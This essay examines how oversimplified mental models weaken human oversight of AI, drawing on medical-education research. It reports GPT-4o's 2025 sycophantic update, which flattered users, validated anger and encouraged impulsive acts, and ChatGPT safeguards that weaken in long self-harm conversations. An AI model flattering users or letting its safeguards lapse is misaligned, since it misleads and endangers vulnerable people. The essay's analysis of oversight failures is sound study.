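# Reductive Mental Models of AI Systems in Human Oversight

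## Mental models, AI systems and the people who oversee them

A mental model is a person's set of causal beliefs about how a system works, used to explain what the system does and predict what it will do next. People who oversee AI systems depend on such models because nobody can test every input or work out a network's behavior directly from its billions of internal numbers. Every mental model leaves things out, but a reductive one leaves out something that matters to its holder's decisions, and so gives wrong answers. Psychologists have studied this problem mostly in other fields, above all medicine. Studies of people judging AI are fewer and newer, so much of what anyone can say about reductive models in AI oversight is inferred by analogy with those fields.

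### An update that passed its review

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong and began a full rollback on Monday.

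OpenAI had reviewed the update in several ways. Staff ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and experienced testers talked with the model. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A small number of users then tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The automated results looked good and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the automated results and the A/B test.

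The A/B test treated thumbs-up ratings as evidence of a good model, which assumes that people approve of answers that serve them well. But people also approve of answers that agree with them, so a more sycophantic model can score higher. OpenAI had already relied on the same assumption in training, when it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The mistaken assumption therefore influenced both the model and the test, and the test would probably have come out well whether or not the assumption was true.

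A bad result gives a reviewer a reason to look again. Most of the results here were good, so the failure stayed hidden.

OpenAI's account covers tests and decisions but does not record what any reviewer believed. Staff had been discussing sycophancy as a risk for a while. The choice of tests suggests that a wrong mental model was at work, but this is an inference, and it describes the review process better than it describes any one person in it.

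### A cluster of causal beliefs

In *Cognitive Transformation Theory*, a paper on how to train judgment, Klein and Baxter (2006) define a mental model as "a cluster of causal beliefs about how things happen." They acknowledge a complaint that Rouse and Morris made in 1986, that people use the term so vaguely that it has little theoretical or practical value. Klein and Hoffman answered that "mental model" covers several kinds of relationship (causal, spatial, organizational, temporal) and that specifying which kind is meant removes most of the vagueness. In oversight, the term refers to beliefs about what causes a system to refuse, comply, make a mistake or change its behavior.

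That answer defines a mental model without settling how to measure one. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that researchers study people's models of AI through interviews, thinking aloud, free drawing, card sorting and prediction tests. Each method makes its own assumptions about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare. The prediction test is probably the most informative for oversight, since someone can draw a sensible diagram of a system and still guess wrongly what it will do. The paper gives the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software should skip. Anyone could check this belief in a minute, but a programmer who holds it may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company.

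Most wrong beliefs are harder to check than that. Klein and Baxter argue that learners need a good mental model to make use of feedback, but also need useful feedback to build a good model. Their argument draws on the training of managers and US Marines, not on people judging AI systems, but something similar happened with GPT-4o. The testers' unease was feedback, and OpenAI had no settled way of weighing it against favorable scores.

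### The parts of a language model system

A language model system is a trained language model together with its instructions, tools, stored memory and filters. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives a minimal account of how these parts fit together, and the steps below mostly follow it.

Developers begin with pretraining. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. By training on a very large body of text, the model learns to approximate how a passage is likely to continue.

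Developers next fine-tune the model, first on examples of good responses and then usually with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Lin stresses that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. People often picture it as a removable layer of manners over a neutral core, so they expect to change one behavior without affecting others.

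After training, the model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The system produces an answer by sampling one token at a time from the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Settings such as "temperature" control how often it picks a less likely token. If a question produces a harmful answer on average once in 200 tries, a tester who asks it ten times has about a 95 percent chance of missing that answer.

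The model works from its context, which contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents the system has added, up to a size limit. With tools, the system can also treat some of the model's outputs as commands, run a search or a program, and add the result to the context. Tools can improve performance substantially. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

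Stored memory sits outside the weights, in logs, user profiles and document collections, and the system copies items from it into the context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a recent kind of stored memory, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious safety concern arises. Filters are separate programs that check inputs or outputs and can block them. The same behavior can come from both weights and filters. In DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, Lin finds political censorship partly in the weights and partly in the official app's filters, so people who test the app are examining a different system from people who test the downloaded model.

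Even the term "the model" may be imprecise. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 at launch as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them and continued to learn from users' behavior.

Overseers can misjudge even their own product. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes. One was a system prompt instruction, added on April 16, to make answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, it hurt coding quality, and Anthropic removed it four days later. An investigator who equated the product with its weights would have missed these causes. Internal use and testing did not reproduce the problems at first because, according to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public, one bug appeared only in stale sessions, and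 the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3 percent drop in quality from a prompt change.

### Auditors, red-teamers and policymakers

Human oversight is the work people do to detect, judge and correct what an AI system does, before or after its release. Some definitions are narrower. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe monitoring and intervention that typically happen while a system is running. The legal duties in the EU's AI Act also cover only part of what oversight can mean. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three layers: correcting single outputs in real time, as when a radiologist fixes one AI-written report; monitoring and adjusting a system's aggregate behavior; and enforcing rules and contracts. The broader definition is more useful for studying mental models,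 because reductive ones do much of their damage when someone decides what to test.

An auditor who reports what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave has to choose which configuration to test and what to test it with, then decide how far the results extend beyond the test. OpenAI faced these choices with gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Testing the models only as shipped would have shown little about what a determined attacker could turn them into. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company therefore trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and in hacking, and tested those. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, partly by clarifying its assumptions about attackers with few resources, which are part of the auditors'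 mental model of the system.

A red-teamer searches for conditions under which an AI system behaves badly, and has to decide where to look and when to stop. A red-teamer who thinks of safety as a filter will try disguised requests that might get past it, while one who thinks safe behavior can gradually weaken during a conversation will spend hours on long, ordinary-looking chats. The two may find quite different faults in the same product.

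Policymakers in legislatures and institutions often have to rely on other people's accounts of the technology when they write rules. Lin's examples are the AI policies of academic publishers. SAGE warns authors that some models have training data only up to a certain year and so may have incomplete knowledge. That is true of the models' weights, but a system with search can fetch newer material. Policymakers would do better to consider whether a particular system does so and how people check its claims.

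### When a simplification does harm

Lin's account of a language model system is useful even though it omits nearly everything that happens inside the network. Lin counts a claim as a misconception when it drops a distinction in a way that can lead people to a mistaken inference about the system. Overseers can therefore treat a simplification as reductive if restoring the missing detail would change the decision at hand. This means a belief that is adequate for one decision may be reductive for another. For example, "It predicts the next token" is a fair description of pretraining but a poor basis for judging what an agent with tools can do.

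The belief that a model which refuses a dangerous request once will keep refusing it may be good enough for a product that answers single questions, but ChatGPT holds long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then give an answer that violates the safeguards many messages later.

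The test results fit this. GPT-4o had a perfect score of 1.000 on OpenAI's standard self-harm test, but on a newer set of long, many-turn conversations it scored 0.849 for self-harm intent and 0.735 for self-harm instructions. OpenAI also made the newer set harder on purpose, so length cannot explain the whole gap. A lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide alleges that the company evaluated GPT-4o's safety almost entirely through isolated prompts, Tech Policy Press reported. OpenAI itself says its older standard set lacks the many-turn conversations of the new one.

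OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a later, starker comparison. OpenAI applied two new tests to the August 15, 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model, which scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Neither test had existed when that version launched. OpenAI built both around cases that its models were handling badly, so the scores do not estimate how often the model failed in ordinary use, but they do establish that it had failures that tests could detect once someone wrote them. An updated version scored 0.976 and 0.926 that October, and before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests that simulate extended conversations on these subjects.

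The test for a harmful simplification has a weakness, which is that it is easiest to apply with hindsight. Beforehand, an overseer can ask the more modest question of whether any planned test would come out differently if the omitted detail mattered. An overseer who tests only one-off prompts, for example, would get the same results whether or not the length of a conversation mattered, and can work that out without having seen a long conversation go wrong.

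### Inattention, overload and automation bias

Oversight also fails for reasons that have little to do with what the overseer believes. Gaube and colleagues, in a framework that is conceptual rather than experimental, give three conditions for successful monitoring. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. Inattention and overload mostly interfere with noticing. For example, a tired reviewer with two hundred other alerts may miss a warning on the screen. Prior beliefs affect interpretation, but in the cases above they probably also limited what information was available, because whoever chooses the tests determines what there is to notice.

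Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output, as when a doctor accepts a program's wrong reading of a scan even though the image contradicts it. It can occur without a reductive mental model, since a doctor who understands the program's weaknesses may still defer to it at the end of a long shift. A reductive model can also have the opposite effect, leading people to dismiss a capable system as a mere text generator. The two overlap when a person thinks a system is equally reliable in every situation, because that belief seems to justify deferring to it.

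The distinction between inattention and a wrong mental model matters most when choosing a remedy. Langer and colleagues say effective oversight depends on access to the relevant knowledge, power over the system, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer can have the last three and still be wrong about how the system works. Shorter shifts and better-designed alerts help people notice problems. But OpenAI's testers had already noticed that the April update felt off. The company had no test for sycophancy, and giving the testers more rest would not have led it to add one.

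## How medical students oversimplify complex concepts

In the late 1980s, Paul Feltovich, Rand Spiro and Richard Coulson published a series of studies on how medical students understand difficult biological ideas, such as the causes of heart failure. The students tended to oversimplify in similar ways, treating changing things as fixed and looking for a single cause where there were several. The researchers named this tendency the reductive bias and traced it to habits of teaching and laboratory research as well as to the students themselves.

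None of the participants was judging an AI system, but the analogy with auditors and red-teamers has some basis. Medical students have learned a simple version of their subject and must now apply it to real cases, and the same is probably true of many people who oversee AI.

### Interviews about hard concepts

*Cognitive Flexibility Theory* (Spiro, Coulson and colleagues, 1988) places medical students between introductory learning and expertise. Teachers of introductory courses mostly want to expose students to the material, and they test whether students can recognize and recall it. Later, students have to "get it right" and apply it to varied cases. The researchers argue that introductory courses can make this harder, even for students who do well in them. Students who have learned from clear examples in separate chapters come to expect the rest of the subject to be just as clear and neatly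 divided.

*Knowledge Acquisition for Application* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Army with the fullest account of the medical work, provides some evidence for the gap between the two stages. The team tested students who had just finished a cardiovascular course. Scores on memory tests did not correlate positively with scores on tests of deeper understanding, or with how well students applied the concepts to clinical tasks.

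The team chose concepts by asking medical teachers and practicing physicians which ones mattered in practice and gave students lasting trouble. They began with their own school and local physicians, then surveyed medical schools across the United States and Canada. This kept the research on ideas that doctors need. Because the concepts were also chosen for their difficulty, the error rates are weak evidence of how often medical students are wrong in general.

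Each student discussed one concept in a taped individual session of about two hours, while a researcher listened and asked follow-up questions. Students first described analogies or other models they might use in thinking about the concept, then discussed the whole concept openly. Later questions covered definitions and basic parts, followed by combinations of ideas and clinical problems. Some of the final problems were meant to expose misconceptions the team already expected, so it was important to have the open discussion before later questions could give anything away.

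Of 28 students, 18 (64 percent) gave the mistaken explanation of heart failure described below, alone or mixed with other causes. They included 7 of 14 first-year students and 11 of 14 second-years, all of whom had recently finished that year's cardiovascular teaching. The researchers counted only clear statements of the belief, so the true share may be higher. The groups are too small to establish that second-year students do worse, but the extra year had clearly not eliminated the mistake.

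The evidence on the other misconceptions is mostly qualitative. The researchers call them common, frequent or widely held and illustrate them with examples from interviews, but they don't report what share of students held each one.

### The forms of reductive bias

Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991), in *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*, set out eleven forms of the bias, each with a biomedical example. One is a tendency to see things as more alike than they are. For example, students often treat the density of blood as the same thing as its viscosity, or stickiness. Both oppose blood flow, but viscosity adds to the resistance of the vessels, while density matters because the heart has to set a mass of blood moving at every beat.

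Students show a static bias when they think about cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute. Venous pressure falls when cardiac output rises, but students often expect it to rise because they mistake the higher rate of flow for a larger amount of blood, which would fill the veins.

Students also look for one explanation where several apply. The graph of muscle force against muscle length is a smooth curve, and students assume that one cause explains all of it, although different causes explain different parts. A related habit is leaving out relevant factors. Muscle force depends on both the physical arrangement of the muscle's parts and how strongly the body's chemistry activates them, but students tend to consider only the arrangement. Both mistakes contribute to the error in the heart failure case.

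Household plumbing is a common classroom analogy for the circulation, and it also oversimplifies. In a rigid pipe with steady pressure, resistance is the main opposition to flow, and it depends largely on the pipe's width. Students apply this to blood vessels and overlook that, because vessels stretch and the heart beats, the heart also uses energy to speed up the blood and move it into and out of the bulging walls. They already know that vessels are flexible, so reminding them would not help much.

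The discreteness bias is the tendency to treat a continuous quantity as a few separate states. Feltovich and colleagues illustrate it with a student from a 1990 study by Myers and others. The student, considering a patient with severe vomiting and diarrhea, reasoned that vomiting loses stomach acid, which can make the body too alkaline, and that severe diarrhea loses bicarbonate, which can make it too acidic. The student concluded that if a patient is going to have one or the other, "it's better to do both of them at the same time," because the pH stays in the middle.

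Both of the student's facts are correct. The mistake was to treat acid and base as if they simply offset each other, apart from everything else the body regulates. Several mechanisms control acidity together, and they interact with the control of fluids. A patient with vomiting and diarrhea is probably already dehydrated, and the combination would almost certainly make that worse. This example comes from one student in one interview, and the 1991 report does not record how many others reasoned the same way.

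Compartmentalization means treating connected ideas separately. Textbooks often cover the relation between pressure and volume in blood vessels in one chapter and the relation between pressure and flow in another. Students need both to understand what opposes the flow of blood, and many fail to put them together. They can make a similar mistake with a diagnosis. They expect the same few concepts, especially resistance, to explain every case of high blood pressure, even though two patients may have it for different reasons.

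Finally, students assume that a part behaves the same way in context as it does in isolation. They apply what physiologists have learned from a single muscle fiber in a laboratory to a beating heart, as if the heart were just the sum of its fibers. Someone who tests a language model without the tools and memory it will have in use may be making a similar assumption, although these studies offer no evidence about that.

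These forms overlap considerably. The 1991 report uses the heart failure misconception to illustrate several of them, and the 1988 paper sorts much the same material into seven broader groups, one of which concerns passive teaching. The list works better as a vocabulary for describing errors than as a set of separate mental mechanisms, which interviews could hardly have distinguished.

The researchers also looked for a general tendency to simplify. They asked 60 medical students many questions about how the world works and how people learn, each with a simpler and a more complex answer. A factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that go together, produced a main cluster of 15 quite different questions whose answers all ran from simple to complex. Some students apparently prefer simple explanations in general. But the study measured stated assumptions, so it does not establish that those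 students misunderstood more medicine.

### Heart failure as overstretching

The heart failure case requires a little physiology. Each muscle fiber contains chains of tiny units called sarcomeres. Each sarcomere has actin filaments at its ends that overlap with myosin filaments in the middle. Small arms on the myosin grip the actin, pull it toward the middle, let go and grip again further along. The sarcomere shortens because the filaments slide past each other, while the filaments themselves stay the same length, so physiologists call this the sliding filament theory. The force of the pull depends on overlap, which determines how many arms can reach the actin, and on activation, the chemical process that determines how many of those arms pull.

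The common belief about heart failure is based only on the overlap between actin and myosin. On this view, the heart gets too big, which stretches its fibers and draws the actin away from the myosin. Fewer of the myosin's arms can then grip the actin, so the heart pumps weakly. This belief extended beyond students. An established cardiovascular physician told the researchers that the left ventricle "can be so dilated that it is no longer functioning," and a 1982 textbook of clinical cardiology explained the loss of force in the same way.

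Spiro and colleagues divide the belief into four parts. The first is that overlap explains everything about how a muscle's force changes with its length. Physiologists measure this change in single fibers of skeletal muscle, the kind that moves the limbs. They hold a fiber at various lengths, activate it and record the tension. As length increases, the tension rises, reaches a plateau and then falls. Overlap explains the plateau and the fall, but according to the researchers, tension is low at short lengths because the fiber automatically shuts down its own activation. When experimenters override the shutdown, tension rises nearly to the plateau.

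Students also assume that heart muscle behaves like skeletal muscle. Skeletal muscle contracts at full activation and holds the contraction, whereas heart muscle only twitches, always at less than full activation, so it can produce more force without changing length. Its tension also keeps rising at lengths where skeletal muscle's tension would fall. No one can observe this fall in heart fibers, because in the laboratory they are damaged or break before they reach most of those lengths.

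The third part of the belief concerns the whole heart. A ventricle that fills with more blood contracts more forcefully, a pattern called the Frank-Starling relationship. Students assume this is the single-fiber curve on a larger scale, with volume in place of length and force falling at the largest volumes. But a large change in volume needs only a small change in length. If a sphere doubles in volume, its circumference grows by only about 26 percent. The fibers of a working heart therefore stay within a narrow range of lengths, mostly on the level part of the curve, and the extra force comes from activation.

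These three beliefs lead students to the fourth, that hearts fail because their fibers have stretched too far. Failing hearts do enlarge, and doctors use enlargement as a sign of the condition. But connective tissue keeps the fibers from stretching that far. The heart also adapts through hypertrophy, adding new sarcomeres to the chain so that each one returns to a more normal length. According to the researchers, students have cause and effect backwards, and the heart gets big because it is failing.

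According to the researchers, the correct explanation is that the muscle of a failing heart is diseased and is not activated strongly enough. Likely causes include damaged sarcomeres, defects in the chemistry of activation and changes in the pumps that move ions in and out of cells. The researchers based this explanation on physiology from the 1960s to the 1980s and acknowledged that laboratory scientists had not yet settled all the details, so the case is better evidence of how students reason than a guide to current cardiology.

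### How the beliefs support one another

Spiro and colleagues argue that the four beliefs, which can be arranged as a chain of reasoning, work more like a network in which each one makes the others easier to hold. A student who thinks that heart fibers lose force at long lengths will readily believe that a very full heart does too. Some textbooks draw the whole-heart curve with a small downturn at the end, which comes from experimenters forcing in volumes that a living heart never reaches. Seeing the downturn makes the student more confident about the fibers. A student can also start with a large, failing heart, look for a cause, and find a ready-made one in the single-fiber curve.

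Size comes up throughout the network, as the length of a fiber, the volume of a ventricle and the bulk of a failing heart, so it seems important even to a student who has not followed the argument. The four beliefs also fit together well, which makes them seem better supported, but this is poor evidence because they all leave out activation, so none could have revealed the problem with the others.

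The team found a second network of beliefs about blood vessels. "Compliance" is the technical term for how easily a vessel stretches, but students tend to give it its everyday sense of giving way, which makes vessels seem passive. It is then easier to think of veins as storage tanks, and of blood pressure as something like the pressure of water in a bucket. Those ideas in turn reinforce the view that vessels are passive. In reality, stretchy arteries store energy when the heart contracts and push blood along between beats.

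Sensible laboratory choices reinforced the network of misconceptions about heart failure. Much of the classic work on length and tension used frog leg muscles, which are large and easy to mount. Experimenters held activation at its maximum to study the effect of length by itself. To get a similar curve for the heart, physiologists used papillary muscle, which controls the valves and does not pump blood, because it is straight enough to measure. They also used drugs to force it into sustained contractions, which heart muscle never makes in the body. These choices made heart muscle look more like skeletal muscle than it is, and made activation look like a constant.

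Teachers and textbook authors then simplified further. They introduced the heart with the curve for skeletal muscle and printed the curves for a single level of activation, since a page has only two dimensions. They covered hypertrophy and heart failure in separate sections. Many students pictured the filaments as a rowing crew or a team pulling on a rope, which represents overlap well but leaves out activation. The researchers later tried to correct this with sets of analogies.

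However, the heart failure chapter in the students' main assigned textbook gave the correct activation account and never mentioned overstretching. Assigning the chapter was evidently not enough to prevent the misconception. People sometimes argue away evidence against their beliefs, using what researchers call knowledge shields, but some of these students may never have noticed that their explanation differed from the book's.

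When the interviewer asked students directly about activation, they often explained parts of it correctly, but then left it out when they explained heart failure. An examiner who had tested each topic separately could easily have concluded that they understood both.

The interviews are good evidence that students held these beliefs together, but weaker evidence of where the beliefs came from. The team found a close match between what students said and what was in textbooks and laboratory methods, but did not give some students a different textbook and compare the results. They present the network as a hypothesis. Unlike a simple chain of reasoning, it explains why students might keep the conclusion even after the assigned textbook corrected one link.

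### Why some misconceptions last

If misconceptions tend to be simpler than the truth, it should be possible to predict which subjects will produce stubborn ones. Feltovich and colleagues propose eight dimensions of difficulty for this purpose.

| Simple end | Difficult end | The question for a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Abstract | Can I picture the process? |
| Discrete | Continuous | Does it come in separate steps or states? |
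| Static | Dynamic | Would a snapshot represent it fairly? |
| Sequential | Simultaneous | Does one thing happen at a time? |
| Mechanical | Organic | Does each effect have an identifiable agent, or does it come from the system as a whole? |
| Separable | Interactive | Do the processes run independently of one another? |
| Universal | Conditional | Does the same rule hold everywhere? |
| Linear | Nonlinear | Are the relationships between quantities linear? |

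They predict that the simpler a misconception is relative to the correct idea, the more readily students will adopt it and the longer they will hold on to it. A student gives up nothing by switching to a correct idea that is just as simple, but switching to a much harder one means exchanging an explanation that feels satisfying for one that takes effort and may feel less clear.

A misconception lasts longer when its parts support one another, when familiar examples seem to confirm it, and when teachers and textbooks repeat it. It also lasts longer when it agrees with basic intuitions about how the world works, which the physicist and education researcher Andrea diSessa called p-prims. For example, students often compare a failing heart to a stretched-out, saggy balloon, and most people have seen a balloon go slack.

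The overstretching belief fits the prediction well. It is easy to picture and follows one simple rule: less overlap means less force. Activation, by contrast, involves many interacting chemical processes, and its effects differ with the length of the muscle. But the researchers already knew about the heart failure case when they drew up the dimensions, so the fit does not test the dimensions. A proper test would score a number of misconceptions first and then check which ones students still held after a course. Feltovich and colleagues propose a more modest use for the scheme, which is to find the parts of a curriculum that need special attention.

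AI overseers might be able to use the eight questions in the same way, going through them before anything goes wrong. For example, a chatbot whose behavior shifts over a long conversation is dynamic and conditional, so the scheme would predict that people will picture its behavior as fixed. This is an extrapolation from medicine and would need evidence from AI oversight itself.

### Useful knowledge in the wrong place

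*Misconceptions Reconceived* (Smith, diSessa and Roschelle, 1994) questions whether students' wrong ideas are best understood as misconceptions. It reviews nearly two decades of research on how people learn mathematics and science, much of which portrayed students as holding flawed ideas that interfere with learning and that teachers must confront and replace. The paper argues that people can build new knowledge only from what they already know, so if students' existing ideas were only obstacles, it would be hard to explain how anyone became an expert.

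Their alternative, often called "knowledge in pieces," is that a person's understanding consists of many small elements, most of them useful in some contexts. Experts and beginners share many of these elements but use them in different situations. Learning then consists mainly of refining and reorganizing them.

One example they discuss is how schoolchildren compare decimals. Some children decide whether 3.4 or 3.671 is larger by ignoring the decimal point and treating both as whole numbers. This gives the correct answer, 3.671, but the same method would lead them to say, wrongly, that 3.12 is larger than 3.4. The children's knowledge of whole numbers is sound, and they need it for the rest of arithmetic. A teacher who set only problems like the first one would not notice the error.

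The heart failure case also seems to involve true beliefs. The sliding filament theory is sound, and filament overlap does explain why skeletal muscle weakens at long lengths. Heart enlargement and heart failure do go together. The student who recommended vomiting and diarrhea had two true facts. Teaching any of these students that what they knew was false would be a mistake.

Spiro, Feltovich and their colleagues had already conceded part of this objection. They say that pieces of the network are sometimes partly correct, and they accept that breaking a problem into parts, or varying one thing at a time, is often good practice. Feltovich and colleagues even borrowed p-prims from diSessa to explain why misconceptions feel right. The objection still applies to the word "bias," which suggests a defect. These researchers deliberately studied concepts that students were likely to get wrong by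 simplifying. They did not count how often the same habit saved a student time and gave the right answer, so their results cannot show that people simplify too much overall.

The objection leaves the findings intact. Smith and colleagues say they accept the empirical results of misconceptions research, and they define a misconception as an idea that produces a systematic pattern of errors, which the overstretching belief does. A mental model can be reductive whether its wrong answers come from a false theory or from true ideas applied in the wrong place, and the difference doesn't matter to someone who has to make a decision. The objection does change the likely remedy. A student with the overstretching belief may not need to give up the sliding filament theory, but does need to learn that the theory cannot explain a failing heart, and that activation can.

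## How people protect a wrong model from contrary evidence

Some of the students who blamed heart failure on overstretched fibers may never have noticed that their textbook disagreed. But even a person who notices that a fact doesn't fit can find a reason to dismiss it. Klein and Baxter define knowledge shields as the arguments learners use to explain away data that challenge their mental models. The learner keeps the belief and may feel that they have dealt with the evidence properly.

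The research on shields comes from medicine and science education. Applying it to people who read AI transcripts is an analogy.

### A case file with a misleading start

One of the most detailed records of people holding on to a wrong idea comes from *LCS*, a study of how people diagnose children's heart disease. The initials stand for "logical competitor set," a group of diseases similar enough for doctors to confuse them. Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues asked twelve people at the University of Minnesota to diagnose four real cases while thinking aloud. Four were medical students who had just finished a six-week course in the specialty, during which each had looked after 25 to 30 patients. Four were trainees who had seen about 150. The four "experts" were two fellows, who were still in training and had seen about 400 patients, and two faculty cardiologists with more than 20 years of practice,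 who estimated that they had seen between 5,000 and 10,000.

Each person read a typed file aloud, one finding at a time, beginning with the patient's history, then the physical examination, the x-ray and the electrocardiogram. They could look back but not skip ahead. The researchers asked for hunches after each part and a diagnosis at the end. Some cases had what the researchers called a garden path design. Strong early signs suggested a common disease, but other findings contradicted it, and the patient had a similar, less familiar disease. This led everyone to roughly the same wrong idea, so the researchers could see who gave it up.

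In the first case, a vibration felt in the chest suggested aortic stenosis, an obstruction to blood leaving the heart. The obstruction is usually at the aortic valve, but it can also be just below or just above it. A tight valve normally clicks as it opens, and the next finding in the file was that there was no click, which was strong evidence that the obstruction was not at the valve. The obstruction was just below it.

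Eight of the twelve finished with the wrong diagnosis. Two students mistakenly thought the missing click supported the valve diagnosis. Another student and a trainee hadn't yet thought of stenosis when they read about the click, and they never went back to it. The remaining four (a student, a trainee and both fellows) recognized that the missing click counted against the valve diagnosis but chose it anyway. So at most half of the wrong answers involved explaining away contrary evidence.

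The transcripts give some idea of how two of those four did it. The student first said that the missing click did not rule out the diagnosis. Then the x-ray showed an enlarged aorta, which a tight valve can cause, and the student decided that the report about the click "may have been a subjective finding of the person examining." The trainee had called the missing click "funny," but stopped worrying about it after seeing the x-ray.

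Feltovich and colleagues trace both reactions to a mistaken causal belief. The student and the trainee seem to have thought that a tight valve enlarges the aorta, which then makes the click. If that were true, a picture of the enlarged aorta would be better evidence than the click, and the click would hardly matter. But a tight valve causes the click and the enlargement separately, so a doctor needs to find both. Their introductory textbook had stated the mistaken version, or at least strongly implied it. Their excuse followed reasonably from this wrong model, which is probably why it satisfied them.

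The second case was a real five-year-old with slightly blue skin. The veins from the child's lungs led to the wrong side of the heart, so blood with and without oxygen mixed before going out to the body. Most participants first thought of a hole between the heart's upper chambers, which is much more common but leaves the skin pink. One trainee knew that the blue skin counted against a hole and had thought of the correct disease, but rejected that diagnosis because they believed a five-year-old was too old to have it.

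People also struggle to give up an idea when they have no alternative. In the first case, six of the eight people who were wrong never considered an obstruction below the valve, though all six knew of the condition and could describe it when the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

Later accounts tend to merge this study with the work on knowledge shields. Klein and Baxter credit a 1997 chapter by Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson with using a garden path design to identify a range of shields among pediatric cardiologists. LITFL's *Cognitive Rigidity*, a page on a medical education website, dates the work to 2001 and puts the number of shields at more than 20. *Accelerated Expertise* (Hoffman, Ward and colleagues, 2013), which Feltovich co-wrote, lists demonstrations of knowledge shields alongside studies of medical students. The Minnesota study is older than any of these. Its first version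 dates from 1980, and a third of its participants were students. Its summary sorts the errors into mistaken facts, mistaken causes, imprecise tests and too few interpretations of a finding, with no category for defending a diagnosis. The study is good evidence that people sometimes keep a diagnosis they have reason to doubt, but it didn't count shields. A figure such as "more than 20" mostly reflects how finely someone has sorted the excuses, and doesn't measure how often people make them.

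### Whether expertise makes it worse

Klein and Baxter also claim that people get better at explaining away contrary evidence as they become more expert. A more sophisticated mental model can account for more facts, including ones that ought to count against it, and an expert can more easily find flaws in unwelcome evidence. They conclude that experts have more trouble than novices in learning new material. They predict that teachers will sometimes find it easier to teach new cognitive skills to trainees at a low intermediate level than to more advanced ones, who have more to unlearn.

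This is a postulate of their theory, and they report no data of their own for it. The garden path cases come fairly close to testing the claim, because they lead experts and novices to the same wrong idea, and the results mostly go against it. In both cases described above, the two cardiologists with over 20 years of practice gave the correct diagnosis and none of the four students did. One of these cardiologists had committed to the wrong idea as firmly as anyone, saying after reading about the vibration in the chest, "Until proved otherwise, now, he must have valvular aortic stenosis." After the next finding, the missing click, the expert immediately turned to the other two sites.

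The two fellows fit the claim better. Both saw that the missing click in the first case and the blue skin in the second counted against their diagnoses, but they kept them anyway. Three of the four students didn't need to explain the click away because they had misread it or passed over it. Perhaps people need some knowledge before an anomaly makes them uncomfortable, and much more before they act on it. But two fellows and two cardiologists are weak evidence for this, and one of the cardiologists got the fourth case wrong.

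Klein and Baxter are mainly concerned with long-held beliefs, such as a theory someone has taught for ten years, rather than a diagnosis made ten minutes ago. They may be right that experts are harder than novices to correct on these. To find out, researchers would need experts and novices who had held the same wrong belief for about the same time. Klein and Baxter also say that experts have tested and abandoned more bad beliefs than novices have, so an expert could be harder to correct and still need correcting less often.

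The claim is therefore a plausible guess about AI oversight. An experienced red-teamer probably knows more ways to dismiss a transcript than a new red-teamer does, but should also be better at judging which dismissals are sound.

### The feeling of understanding

People who believe they can explain how something works have little reason to look closely at an exception. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood ordinary devices such as zippers, speedometers and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell by about a point and stayed down after a further question that required them to use what they knew. Rozenblit and Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker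 for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films or how to carry out a familiar procedure, so it isn't just a general tendency to overrate oneself.

Some evidence suggests that people judging AI show the same effect. Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave people without technical training explanations of an AI system's individual predictions. The participants felt they understood how the system worked overall, but this feeling weakened once the researchers examined their understanding. Professional auditors might do better than these participants.

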